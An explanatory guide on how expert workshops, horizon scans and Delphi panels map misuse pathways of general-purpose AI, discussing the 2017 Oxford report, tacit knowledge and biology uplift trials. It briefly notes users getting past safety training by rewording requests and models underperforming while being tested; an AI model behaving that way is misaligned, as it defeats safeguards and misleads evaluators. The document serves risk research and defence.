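# How Expert Workshops Map the Misuse of General-Purpose AI Models

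## What is a misuse pathway, and why are experts asked to map it?

Expert workshops on AI misuse are structured meetings in which people with practical knowledge of crime, security, science or AI development work out how someone could use an AI model to do harm, and where someone else could intervene. Universities, companies and research institutes run them. Some last a single day and produce a list of concerns, while others question a panel over several rounds and produce probabilities. The usual result is a kind of map, a written account of the routes from a harmful aim to actual harm, with a judgement about which routes deserve attention.

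### The basic terms

A *general-purpose AI model* can do many kinds of task, and developers can build it into many products. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the EU AI Act's definition, which requires a model to be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", regardless of how its maker brings it to market.

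The model is only one part of the system people use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as the system around it, with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Some safeguards are in that surrounding system. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has released for others to run unsupervised, so anyone who downloads it can use it without those safeguards.

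*Misuse* here means "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", the definition given in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023). This excludes accidents, incompetence, and malfunctions of the AI system itself. A software agent that wipes a company's files is being misused if a saboteur told it to, but malfunctioning if it did so by mistake. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that misuse is a contentious and political concept, and they limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would probably condemn. A workshop on state surveillance could not avoid the dispute this way, because the government doing the surveillance would call it policing.

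A *misuse pathway* is the sequence of steps by which a person with a harmful aim could use an AI model to cause harm. Many of those steps may not involve AI. In Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse Chain, an attacker first gathers AI and other capabilities, the misuse then reaches its victims, and responses such as punishment follow. They illustrate the importance of the non-AI steps with a toxin designed on a computer, which harms nobody until someone obtains the ingredients and makes it. Export controls on chemical weapons therefore focus on materials.

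A *control point* is a step where someone other than the attacker can prevent, detect or slow the misuse. A control can be useful even if the attack succeeds. For example, if a developer can trace the generated text used in a fraud back to its source, the police have a lead. But Anderljung and Hazell warn that a control that restricts a capability can reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse.

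*Uplift* is how much more an attacker can achieve with an AI model than with the other means available. A model can give out dangerous information and still provide no uplift if the attacker could have found the same information in a library. Some companies use "marginal risk" to mean nearly the same thing. Uplift can also be negative. Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026), in *Violet Teaming in Practice*, describe a workshop whose participants played attackers deciding whether to acquire a hypothetical AI tool for disease surveillance. They found that using the tool to design a harmful agent was more complicated and less efficient than using simpler alternatives.

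In impersonation fraud, for instance, the fraudster chooses a victim, clones the voice of someone the victim trusts, and phones the victim to get a bank transfer. These steps are the pathway, and the bank's check on an unusual payment is a control point. The uplift is how much more the fraudster gets by using the cloned voice than by sending an ordinary scam email.

### Why incident records and model tests leave gaps

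Experts are asked to map misuse pathways because incident data alone can't show how models might be misused. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, monitors reported AI incidents, and its monthly count of events involving AI-generated content has risen a good deal since 2021. But the count doesn't separate an increase in crime from an increase in reporting. It also misses unreported incidents, and people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud out of embarrassment or fear of further harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote a convincing phishing email. No record of past incidents can contain a misuse that nobody has yet tried, and waiting for more data is a poor way to prepare for misuse that is rare and very destructive.

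Unlike incident records, tests before release can help anticipate harm, but they only measure whether a model can do the task the tester set. Much more has to happen before that ability leads to harm. Part of the problem is what the same report calls the "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. In one study it describes, researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Those errors were malfunctions, not misuse, but a benchmark that misses one can presumably miss the other. In experiments, some models have also underperformed when researchers were testing them. Nobody wants to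 run some tests in full, because a realistic version would have the model take part in weapons work.

In 2025, several developers released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting and handling materials would still hold such novices back.

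A general-purpose AI model is harder to test than a car brake, which has one known purpose. The model has no fixed list of uses, so it has no fixed list of misuses either, and a test covers only the misuses its designer thought of. Even those can get through, since users have got past safety training just by rewording a request.

Experts can help map a misuse pathway by judging which steps an attacker would find hard, which alternatives are already cheap, and who could intervene. A group of experts can all be wrong, but their judgements can still improve what researchers measure. For *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), researchers took drafts of a model test to law-enforcement and policy officials at five points: the map of the misuse lifecycle, the choice of scenarios, the profiles of the attackers, the wording of the prompts and the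 scoring rules. Whether the finished test measures the right aspects of a model's behaviour depends a good deal on those meetings.

### Four exercises and what they produce

Organisers use the word "workshop" for exercises that have little in common. The useful way to tell them apart is by their inputs and outputs.

| Exercise | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon scan | Experts' early observations of new tools, tricks and trends | A broad list of possible misuses, most of them thinly evidenced |
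| Adversarial role-play | A scenario and an attacker with a stated aim and resources | Candidate misuse pathways, including some that the players gave up on |
| Expert probing of a live model | Access to a working model, and experts' attempts to get harmful help from it | A record of weaknesses in that model, as it stood that day |
| Numerical elicitation | Precisely worded questions and background evidence | Probabilities or quantities, ideally with ranges |

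A horizon scan is a structured search for developments that may matter later and that few people have noticed yet. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) is close to a horizon scan, though it was not labelled as one. The researchers held five six-hour workshops at Google offices between March 2024 and January 2025, each on a different field, such as child safety or election integrity. They worked partly from stories about possible futures.

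Role-play is narrower, focusing on a particular attacker and often a particular technology. Batalis and colleagues still wanted a wide range of ideas from their exercise, and state that they were not trying to quantify the risk. An expert who probes a live model, by contrast, gets evidence about something that exists, but that evidence is patchy. Results vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have and which tools the model can reach, and a team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low.

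In numerical elicitation, experts give their judgements as figures. In a Delphi study, a common form of this, panel members answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons before revising their own. The figures are easy to compare and to use in a decision. They can also look better founded than they are, since a panel can give an event a 5% probability when none of its members can check that figure.

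"Red teaming" means taking an adversary's role to find weaknesses. It is the term most likely to mislead here because people use it both for role-play on paper and for attacks on a real system. If a developer announces only that outside experts "red-teamed" a model, readers can't tell whether any of those experts used the model.

### The Oxford workshop of 2017

An early example of the practice was "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", a meeting held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) combined notes from the discussions with their own research in the resulting report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published a year later.

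The published list has 36 participants, with expertise in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Seven worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft. At least nine came from the two chairs' institutes, and none of the listed affiliations is a police force, bank or government department. The participants met under Chatham House rules, which let people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

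The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, emphasizing underexplored risks. In the afternoon, small groups discussed security domains and scenarios, and then possible defences. A smaller group returned on the second day and voted on which countermeasures seemed useful and tractable, but nobody appears to have ranked the threats. Brundage and Avin's team then sent a draft to all attendees and other specialists, and noted that not every participant endorsed every finding.

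The report covers deliberate attacks with AI that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or seemed plausible within five years. It divides them into three domains:

- **Digital security:** attacks on computer systems and their users, such as automated hacking and personalised phishing.
- **Physical security:** attacks on people or infrastructure, for example with drones or subverted vehicles.
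- **Political security:** surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video that damage public debate or help a state suppress dissent.

The central argument is that AI can lower the labour cost of an attack. A fraudster who researches each victim and writes a tailored message succeeds more often than one who sends everybody the same message, but can reach far fewer people. If software does the research and writing, that trade-off eases. More people can carry out tailored attacks, they can do so more often, and they can target victims who were previously not worth the effort. Brundage and colleagues also expected new kinds of attack, including some that exploit flaws in AI systems, and thought attackers would become harder to identify.

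Brundage and colleagues made the argument concrete with short fictional scenarios. In one, a robot's administrator who likes model trains opens a brochure for a train sale, and malware inside it steals her password. In another, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry. In a third, police confront a man at work because a prediction system has flagged his angry posts and his shopping. They warned that the scenarios were neither firm forecasts nor a complete list. The scenarios are useful because writing one forces the writer to fill in the steps. In the first, people have to profile the administrator, write the malware and buy the password, and a defender might interfere with each step.

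The report also has sections on "points of control". For digital attacks, these include users' own alertness, the law, and large email providers, whose spam filters protect millions of people at once. One case arose while the team was still writing, when face-swapped pornographic videos began to spread online in late 2017 and Reddit and other sites cracked down on them. The crackdown did not fully succeed, but Brundage and colleagues thought it had probably slowed the technique's spread, at least among less sophisticated users.

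The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence makes four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take the possible misuse of their work seriously and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. The field should borrow tested practices from areas such as computer security, especially red teaming. A wider range of people should also join the discussion, including at workshops like the one in Oxford.

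Most AI systems in 2017 were built for one task, such as recognising images or playing Go. In July 2023, *Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023) mapped the risks of general-purpose models as a class, with misuse as one category alongside unreliability and systemic risks. Practice has since moved from one-off meetings towards routine company processes and regulation. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and in July of that year the European Commission released a voluntary code with a chapter on safety. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

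### Find, describe, rank, estimate, monitor

A complete mapping has five stages. *Finding* means collecting candidate misuses, including odd ones. *Describing* means writing down each misuse's steps, its control points, and the assumed attacker's aim, skill, money, time and access. *Ranking* means deciding which pathways get the limited attention available. *Estimating* means putting figures on them, such as how often an attack would succeed and how much harm it would do with and without the AI model. *Monitoring* means keeping the map current as models, prices and defences change, and it works best if people have agreed beforehand which observation would make them review the map.

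An exercise does not have to include all five stages. The Oxford group found and described threats and voted on remedies, but did not estimate how likely its scenarios were. Stopping early can be sensible, since a police force may need only a ranking to decide where to put its staff. Skipping a stage in the middle is riskier. If organisers ask a panel for the probability of "AI-enabled fraud" before anyone has described a pathway, each member may well estimate the probability of a different crime.

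## What do experts know that written sources and model tests miss?

A list of steps doesn't show which steps are hard. People who have done the work, or who have spent years catching others who do it, can often say where a plan would go wrong even when every step appears in a textbook. They draw much of this from *tacit knowledge*, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down.

### Where the idea comes from

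The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face in a crowd without being able to list the features they used, and professional skill is often similar. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a laboratory safety specialist uses Polanyi's term "tacit" for know-how picked up over nearly three decades.

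The sociologist Harry Collins observed this in the early 1970s, when he followed British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. None of them succeeded using published articles alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built a working laser, and some laboratories failed even with that help.

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unwritten. *Relational* knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been, perhaps because it is secret or seems too obvious to mention. *Somatic* knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. *Collective* knowledge comes from living among a group, like knowing how much small talk a colleague expects. A workshop or an AI model can pass on relational knowledge in words, but neither can do much to teach physical skills.

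Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). Designers at American weapons laboratories told them that they relied on judgement they had learned over years from older colleagues. Later national programmes generally took longer than the Manhattan Project, although much more of the physics was public by then. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented". Someone could still reinvent them, but would have to redo much of the work.

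Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley have made a similar case about biological weapons. Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) criticises threat assessments that assumed anyone could repeat a published method. Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) emphasises the role of organisation. Teams hold much of the know-how, so secrecy and poor management can destroy it, and some very well-funded programmes produced disappointing results.

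All of this describes the period before chatbots, and even then the barrier was not constant. Revill and Jefferson argued that information and communications technology had already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. For instance, a video can show a hand movement that a journal article leaves out.

### A barrier for attackers, evidence for workshops

An attacker who lacks tacit knowledge has to practise, recruit someone who has it, or find a substitute, which might be an AI model. In a workshop, practitioners with this knowledge can say which steps an attacker would probably fail at, because they know where the work goes wrong.

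A piece of know-how may matter in only one of these ways. A fraud analyst may know from experience which payments a bank's staff tend to approve without much checking. This knowledge is valuable to a workshop, but lacking it hardly holds back a fraudster who can find out by attempting a hundred payments. A novice who lacks a scientist's steady hands faces a serious barrier, but in a workshop the scientist can only report that the skill takes months to learn.

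Drawing out experts' know-how can also create an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information. If a scientist explains how to get past a difficult step and someone writes the explanation down, that record removes part of the barrier the workshop was meant to measure. Facilitators can avoid most of this risk by recording that a step is hard, who tends to fail at it and how long it takes to learn, but not how to get past it.

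### How facilitators draw it out

Experts who are simply asked what they know tend to give the textbook version. Facilitators learn more by asking about a particular event, person or plan.

One well-established technique is to walk an expert through a past case. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed a version called the critical decision method in the 1980s, partly through interviews with fire commanders. The interviewer takes one difficult incident, sets out its timeline, and then goes back over each decision, asking what the commander noticed, what else he considered, and what someone with less experience might have done. An investigator who goes through a closed fraud case this way might remember a small oddity that prompted the first phone call but was never recorded in the file.

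But people remember events as tidier than they were, and they invent reasons for things they did out of habit. Using the original records can help. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) is a test for AI agents built from real laboratory records, cut off at the point where the laboratory had to choose its next step. A facilitator could likewise show an expert the file only up to the decision, so that hindsight influences the answer less. Even with records, the technique cannot recover a case that nobody detected.

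Asking where novices get stuck brings out steps that experts perform without thinking. Teachers are probably the best people to ask, since they have recently watched beginners fail. Someone who learned a technique twenty years ago may have forgotten that it was hard, or may overrate its difficulty because learning it took so much effort. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found that expectations of difficulty were wrong in both directions when 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. Far fewer people finished the core sequence than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested, but cell culture was easier than expected. The researchers had thought it would be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded.

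Facilitators can also ask a group to suppose that an attacker's plan has failed and to explain why. Klein proposed this exercise, the premortem, for business projects in 2007. It makes doubts easier to voice and brings out obstacles that don't belong to any technical step, such as a suspicious supplier or an accomplice who loses his nerve. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* describes interviews that come close to this, in which biosecurity professionals were asked why biological attacks are so rare. She reports that practitioners concentrate on what limits an attacker, whereas AI researchers concentrate on ways AI could help. A premortem gives reasons but not probabilities. A group looking for obstacles will find some whether or not they would stop anybody, which is one reason to have experts play the attacker as well.

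Pairing practitioners with model developers is useful because each can see errors that the other misses. A developer can see that a model answers fluently about virology or money laundering, but often can't tell whether the advice would work. A practitioner can tell, but may not know what the model could do with better instructions or a search tool. In the *Multi-Turn Framework* project, a slower version of this exchange took place when law-enforcement officials reviewed successive drafts of a fraud test. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests of biological models should likewise use scientists' long experience of judging which research could cause serious harm.

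Pairing an expert with a model can give a misleading picture of what novices could do with it. A virologist knows what to ask and recognises a bad answer, so the session may show the model at its most helpful. A good answer also does not show that anyone could carry out what it describes.

### What each profession adds

In the impersonation fraud described earlier, a caller uses a cloned voice to persuade someone to transfer money. A detective can explain how such groups recruit, who moves the money and how they usually get caught. Many frauds depend on practical steps such as finding someone willing to lend a bank account, which a test of the voice model would never reveal. But detectives learn mostly from the offenders they catch, who may be more careless than the rest.

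The bank's fraud analysts see many more attempts, including failures. They know which checks stop payments and how quickly fraudsters adapt after a check changes. But they mostly see transactions, so they may not know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic. If the detective and the analyst disagree about which step is hardest, the facilitator should find out which cases each of them has in mind before trying to settle the disagreement.

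Laboratory scientists know why experiments fail and can identify problems that a beginner wouldn't notice. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* describes knowing why one delicate experiment failed and how to fix the next as an essential skill that textbooks alone cannot teach. Scientists' views on what an attacker would want deserve less weight. Olvera argues that attackers choose bombs, guns and cyberattacks over biological weapons because they are cheaper and more controllable. That may well be right, but a workshop should put the claim to someone who has studied attackers.

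### Do AI models supply the missing know-how?

If a model can supply tacit knowledge, an expert's warning that a step is hard may be out of date. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) asks whether AI meaningfully lowers the barrier posed by tacit knowledge or only makes the explicit part of the work easier.

The best-known evidence that models do lower it is the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test. Its developers came mainly from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety. Virologists with PhDs wrote and checked its 322 questions, which cover practical laboratory problems and are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the web. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*, OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% and human experts averaged 22.1%. o3 also outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialisms. Hindustan Times reported that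 by May 2026 the latest models were scoring 55% to 61%, about level with teams of top virologists.

The test's format partly explains why the experts, who run laboratories, averaged only 22%. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model has to pick out every correct one. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, as many of them presumably would at work.

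The "tacit" knowledge being tested is what Collins calls relational. It is hard to find in print, but people can put it into words, as the virologists did when they wrote the questions and answers. High scores are good evidence that models now have a lot of this knowledge, but they are no evidence about manual skill. The knowledge is also not confined to models that a company can supervise. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports OpenAI's 2025 finding that the best models, including open-weight ones, came within five percentage points of estimated expert performance on a different test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

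In tests, novices can get a good deal of this knowledge from the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on long written and computer-based problems, with or without access to several models. On the VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts scored 22.2%. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate across all eight sets of tasks, but that figure appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times. The written tests also relied on only ten people. On most of the tests, the best model did better on its own, so the novices probably didn't get everything it could offer.

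### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues tested whether this help carries over to physical work. Their 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers. The researchers mainly compared how many people in each group completed three core tasks modelling part of the work of producing a virus.

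Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). No individual task showed a statistically significant difference either, although more people succeeded at cell culture with models (68.8% compared with 55.3%). People with models also tended to get further through the work, with a larger share succeeding at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

With only nine completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they actually saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They therefore pooled the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These results are compatible with models slightly hindering users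 or helping them quite a lot, but are hard to reconcile with a very large benefit on each task, at least for those models and those users.

One likely reason the written test and the laboratory trial led to different conclusions is that an expert has already described the problem in a test question. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it and then judge the answer. One of the trial's authors told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. The trial found no sign of this, but its participants were all close to beginners, so it was not a good test of the idea.

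Manual and visual skill probably matter too. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits the idea that some know-how is easier to show than to explain. The scoring also differs. A written test gives credit for each question, but someone who succeeded at two of the three core tasks counted as a failure.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations and found only partial support for the explanation that the models had the knowledge and the novices lacked the lab skills. One task began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, so the physical work looked like the main obstacle. But many had requested wrong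 materials along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did.

This reanalysis weakens the trial's evidence for a barrier of manual skill. Some barrier remains, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and those who planned well may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect that future trials could show more uplift. Their prediction is reasonable, but nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of novices doing physical laboratory work with 2026 models. The prediction also comes from researchers at RAND and at SecureBio, which helped create the VCT.

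Newer written tests suggest that AI agents still have weak judgement. In the LabBench test, which covers 20 decisions from drug discovery and genomics, the best two agents met about 41% of the criteria for a good next step. Reilly and colleagues found that the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, but giving such a hint takes experience that a novice working alone lacks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, notes that older tests often use images chosen for scientific papers and so may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

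### What partial help is worth

An attacker has to complete every step, even if models help with some of them. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that an attacker with a 50% chance of completing each of seven steps has less than a 1% chance of completing them all. Making one step certain would only double that chance.

But by the same arithmetic, a modest improvement at every step has a much larger effect. If a model multiplied each step's chance of success by the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated, from 50% to about 71%, the chance of completing all seven would rise from 0.8% to about 9%. Neither calculation is a forecast. Both ignore that a failed step can be repeated, and there is no good reason to think that a model would help equally with all seven. But the gap between the two results shows why a workshop should ask about each step separately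 instead of asking whether AI helps with biological weapons.

The laboratory results are a poor guide to fraud, because a model can produce a fraudulent message or a cloned voice without anyone's manual skill. Collective knowledge matters more, since a caller posing as a finance director has to sound like one, and language models can imitate much of this knowledge. Moving the money afterwards may still depend on accomplices and experience.

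When practitioners call a step hard, a facilitator can ask whether a colleague could talk a beginner through it over the phone, perhaps with a few photographs. If so, a model may be able to do the same now or fairly soon. If the colleague would have to be in the room, the step will probably stay hard for longer.

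## How does a horizon-scanning workshop find possible misuses?

Practitioners can judge the steps of a misuse only after somebody has thought of it. A horizon scan collects ideas from many people and cuts them down to a list short enough to study. The best-documented version comes from conservation science, where researchers use it to look for new threats to nature. *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) describes the approach for science and policy in general. Specialists in biological engineering have since used it twice to survey their field, including how people might misuse biological engineering.

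### From an open question to a short list

The organisers begin by choosing the subject and the time span. Horizon scans usually look 10 to 20 years ahead, according to *Trouble on the horizon* (Hulme, 2024), a review of methods for anticipating invasive species. That is probably too long for AI misuse, because the models change within months, and the Oxford workshop of 2017 looked only five years ahead. Choosing the subject also means deciding whose problems count. AI tools can therefore do little of this first stage, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025), though a chatbot's answers may give the organisers something to discuss.

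The organisers then recruit a panel, often of 10 to 20 experts, and ask each member for a few written suggestions, which need to be about equally broad. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, warn that a broad topic typically outscores a specific one because it contains so many smaller issues, but is usually too familiar and vague to inform decisions. They gave participants an example framed at five scales, ranging from "dual-use" research, which can both help and harm people, to a single symposium about pausing one type of it. They asked for issues near the middle, such as changes in how that type of research is regulated. For AI, "fraud" would be too broad and one forged call to one company too narrow, but cloned voices that get past banks' telephone identity checks would be about right.

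The organisers merge duplicates into a long list, remove the proposers' names and send the list to everyone. Each member privately scores every issue, often out of 1,000, for how well it suits the scan. Some people score more generously than others, so the organisers standardise the scores before averaging them. They take a person's score for an issue (x), subtract that person's average score (m), and divide by the standard deviation (s), a measure of how widely the person's scores vary:

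z = (x − m) / s

If one member's scores average 700 with a standard deviation of 100, and another's average 400 with a standard deviation of 200, an 800 from the first and a 600 from the second both become +1. The conversion also removes each member's opinion of the list as a whole, so someone who thinks every suggestion is far-fetched ends up with the same average, zero, as someone who finds them all alarming.

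Roughly the top half of the list goes forward to a workshop. Wintle and colleagues first let participants keep issues that were about to be cut, and this saved two. Before the meeting, participants read up on a few issues they did not propose, so that the proposer isn't the only one who knows the subject. At the workshop they discuss each issue, score it again in private and check the list for overlaps. The organisers then publish the final list with a short description of each issue.

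In *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, participants gave scores near 1 to issues that were already well known or unlikely to matter much, and near 1,000 to little-known issues that were likely to have large effects. A high score therefore does not mean that a threat is among the worst. Ordinary phishing would score close to 1 on this scale, however much money people lose to it. Organisers who want to rank threats, as in University College London's workshop on AI-enabled crime or a Delphi study with 272 experts, have to ask participants a different question.

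### What the Delphi principle guards against

The private scoring and the second round come from the Delphi technique, which forecasters have used since the 1950s. *Defining Elimination of Genital Warts*, a medical study that used a modified form of the technique, lists four elements of a conventional Delphi study: repeated rounds, anonymity, controlled feedback and a group judgement. "Controlled feedback" means the organisers decide what members see of one another's answers.

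Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to one another. In an open vote, a junior analyst may hesitate to contradict a famous professor, and others may follow whoever spoke first. Anonymous answers give every expert equal weight and limit the influence of dominant individuals, according to *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health*, a Delphi study on the use of AI in health emergencies. Anonymity does not protect against a mistake that the whole panel shares.

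Revising scores lets participants correct a badly informed first answer. A software engineer might give a low score to a fraud that depends on borrowed bank accounts, until an investigator explains how easy those are to get. But people who see the group's average may drift towards it. *Identifying the Science and Technology Dimensions of Emerging Public Policy Issues* describes a procedure in which people with outlying scores either change them or justify them. The option to keep an outlying score matters in a search for misuse, because a detective who alone gives a trick a high score may be the only person present who has seen it used.

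Discussion brings out this kind of private knowledge. It also reveals when two people have scored different things under the same name. But talking face to face gives confident speakers back the influence that anonymity was meant to limit, so someone has to manage the conversation. Some Delphi workshops give up anonymity to reach agreement faster. Horizon scans in the conservation tradition combine open discussion with secret scoring, and the organisers don't press participants to agree.

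### The bioengineering scan of 2020

Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) documented their procedure in unusual detail in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* and published the anonymous score sheets. They followed the IDEA protocol, a newer relative of Delphi. A panel of six recruited 38 participants from six continents, half of whom had not taken part in the 2017 scan. The organisers asked each participant for two to five issues and merged duplicates, which left a long list of 83.

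Participants had about three weeks to give each issue a different score from 0 to 1,000, based on its combined plausibility, novelty and impact. They also marked whether they had heard of each issue before. The 41 highest-scoring issues went to a one-day workshop in Cambridge in October 2019, which 25 of the 38 participants attended. A second round of scoring there reduced the list to 20. Kemp and colleagues grouped the 20 by whether they expected each issue to matter within five years, in five to ten years, or later. They did not rank the issues, because they thought a ranking would exaggerate small differences.

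With a single combined score, an issue that is likely but only mildly harmful can score the same as one that is unlikely but devastating, and a reader can't tell from the score which kind of issue it is. Kemp and colleagues considered scoring the three criteria separately, but decided that this would burden participants for little benefit. They also decided against asking participants how sure they were, because experts are poor at judging their own uncertainty.

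Kemp and colleagues had at least two participants, called "cynics", research each issue before the discussion, and the person who had proposed it stayed silent until three others had spoken. They also appointed devil's advocates without telling the group. Two suggested more speculative issues at the start, and two others argued against the prevailing view at the workshop.

Kemp and colleagues thought the devil's advocates were useful because four of their nine early suggestions reached the final list. But about two of any nine suggestions would have reached it by chance, so the difference may be luck. The devil's advocates' suggestions were also not much more obscure than the others, since on average 68% of participants had already heard of them, compared with 70% for all issues.

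The evidence that discussion changed people's minds is better. Eleven of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 in the first round, including four of the eventual top five. Some of these changes may have come from a change of voters, because 13 of the original scorers were absent. The changes also don't show that the second list was better than the first. The workshop spent about ten minutes on each of the 41 issues, almost seven hours in total. Ten minutes may be enough to decide whether an idea deserves study, but not to work out its misuse pathway.

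Security issues made the final list, but usually as the drawback of something useful. Only one of the 20 titles was explicitly about malicious use. It concerned advanced neurochemistry, and Kemp and colleagues placed it more than ten years away. They thought the attackers could include governments, which might use drugs to make a population more submissive. They expected the regulation of DNA databases to matter within five years, and there they worried more about misuse by states and police than about weak cloud security.

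The descriptions of the remaining issues include other possible misuses. For example, remote "cloud labs" carry out experiments for customers off-site and may not ask why a customer wants an experiment done. Asking would give the lab a chance to stop misuse, and that finding alone would have made the scan useful to a regulator.

Participants also identified "misuse of technology" as one of seven themes running through their discussions, but judged all seven too imprecise for the final list. The 2017 list had one entry for corporate espionage and biocrime and another for making illegal drugs with engineered organisms. Their absence from the 2020 list doesn't mean those risks had gone away. Kemp and colleagues attribute the differences to a broader definition of the field, new participants, and changes in research and the world.

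When a scan covers a whole field, possible misuses compete for places with topics such as drought-resistant crops and replacement organs. Organisers can avoid this by limiting the scan to misuse, as the World Health Organization did with a scan limited to dual-use concerns. According to CSER, the Cambridge centre whose researcher Luke Kemp prepared the scan's report, experts chose 15 priorities for the next two decades.

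### The 2026 scan of AI agents

Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues used a looser method for *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, published in July 2026. Agentic AI systems plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. Thirty experts from universities, industry and government met in Valencia on three consecutive days in March 2026 and stayed in the same three groups throughout.

The lead researcher first gave an overview of recent developments, using an autonomous assistant called OpenClaw as the example. On the first day, three groups listed likely future uses of agents and the security and privacy problems that might come with them. They spent the second day on what makes those problems hard to solve, and the third on what researchers, developers and policymakers should do. Each day, people wrote down ideas alone, sorted them with three or four others, and combined the results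 with the rest of their group. The facilitators summarised all the groups' work after each session, and the next day started from that summary.

Jenkins and colleagues report no private scoring and no second vote, so their exercise lacks the main protections of a Delphi study. They present the "most salient" challenges, but a reader can't tell whether 20 participants or two thought a particular challenge important. They also used a language model to help summarise the moderators' notes and cluster similar themes. This saves time, but a summary can easily omit odd remarks, which are a large part of what a horizon scan is meant to collect.

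The findings fall under four themes:

- **Responsibility:** Several companies may supply the parts of one agent, so it can be hard to establish who controlled the step that caused harm. Detailed logs would help, but they are also a form of surveillance.
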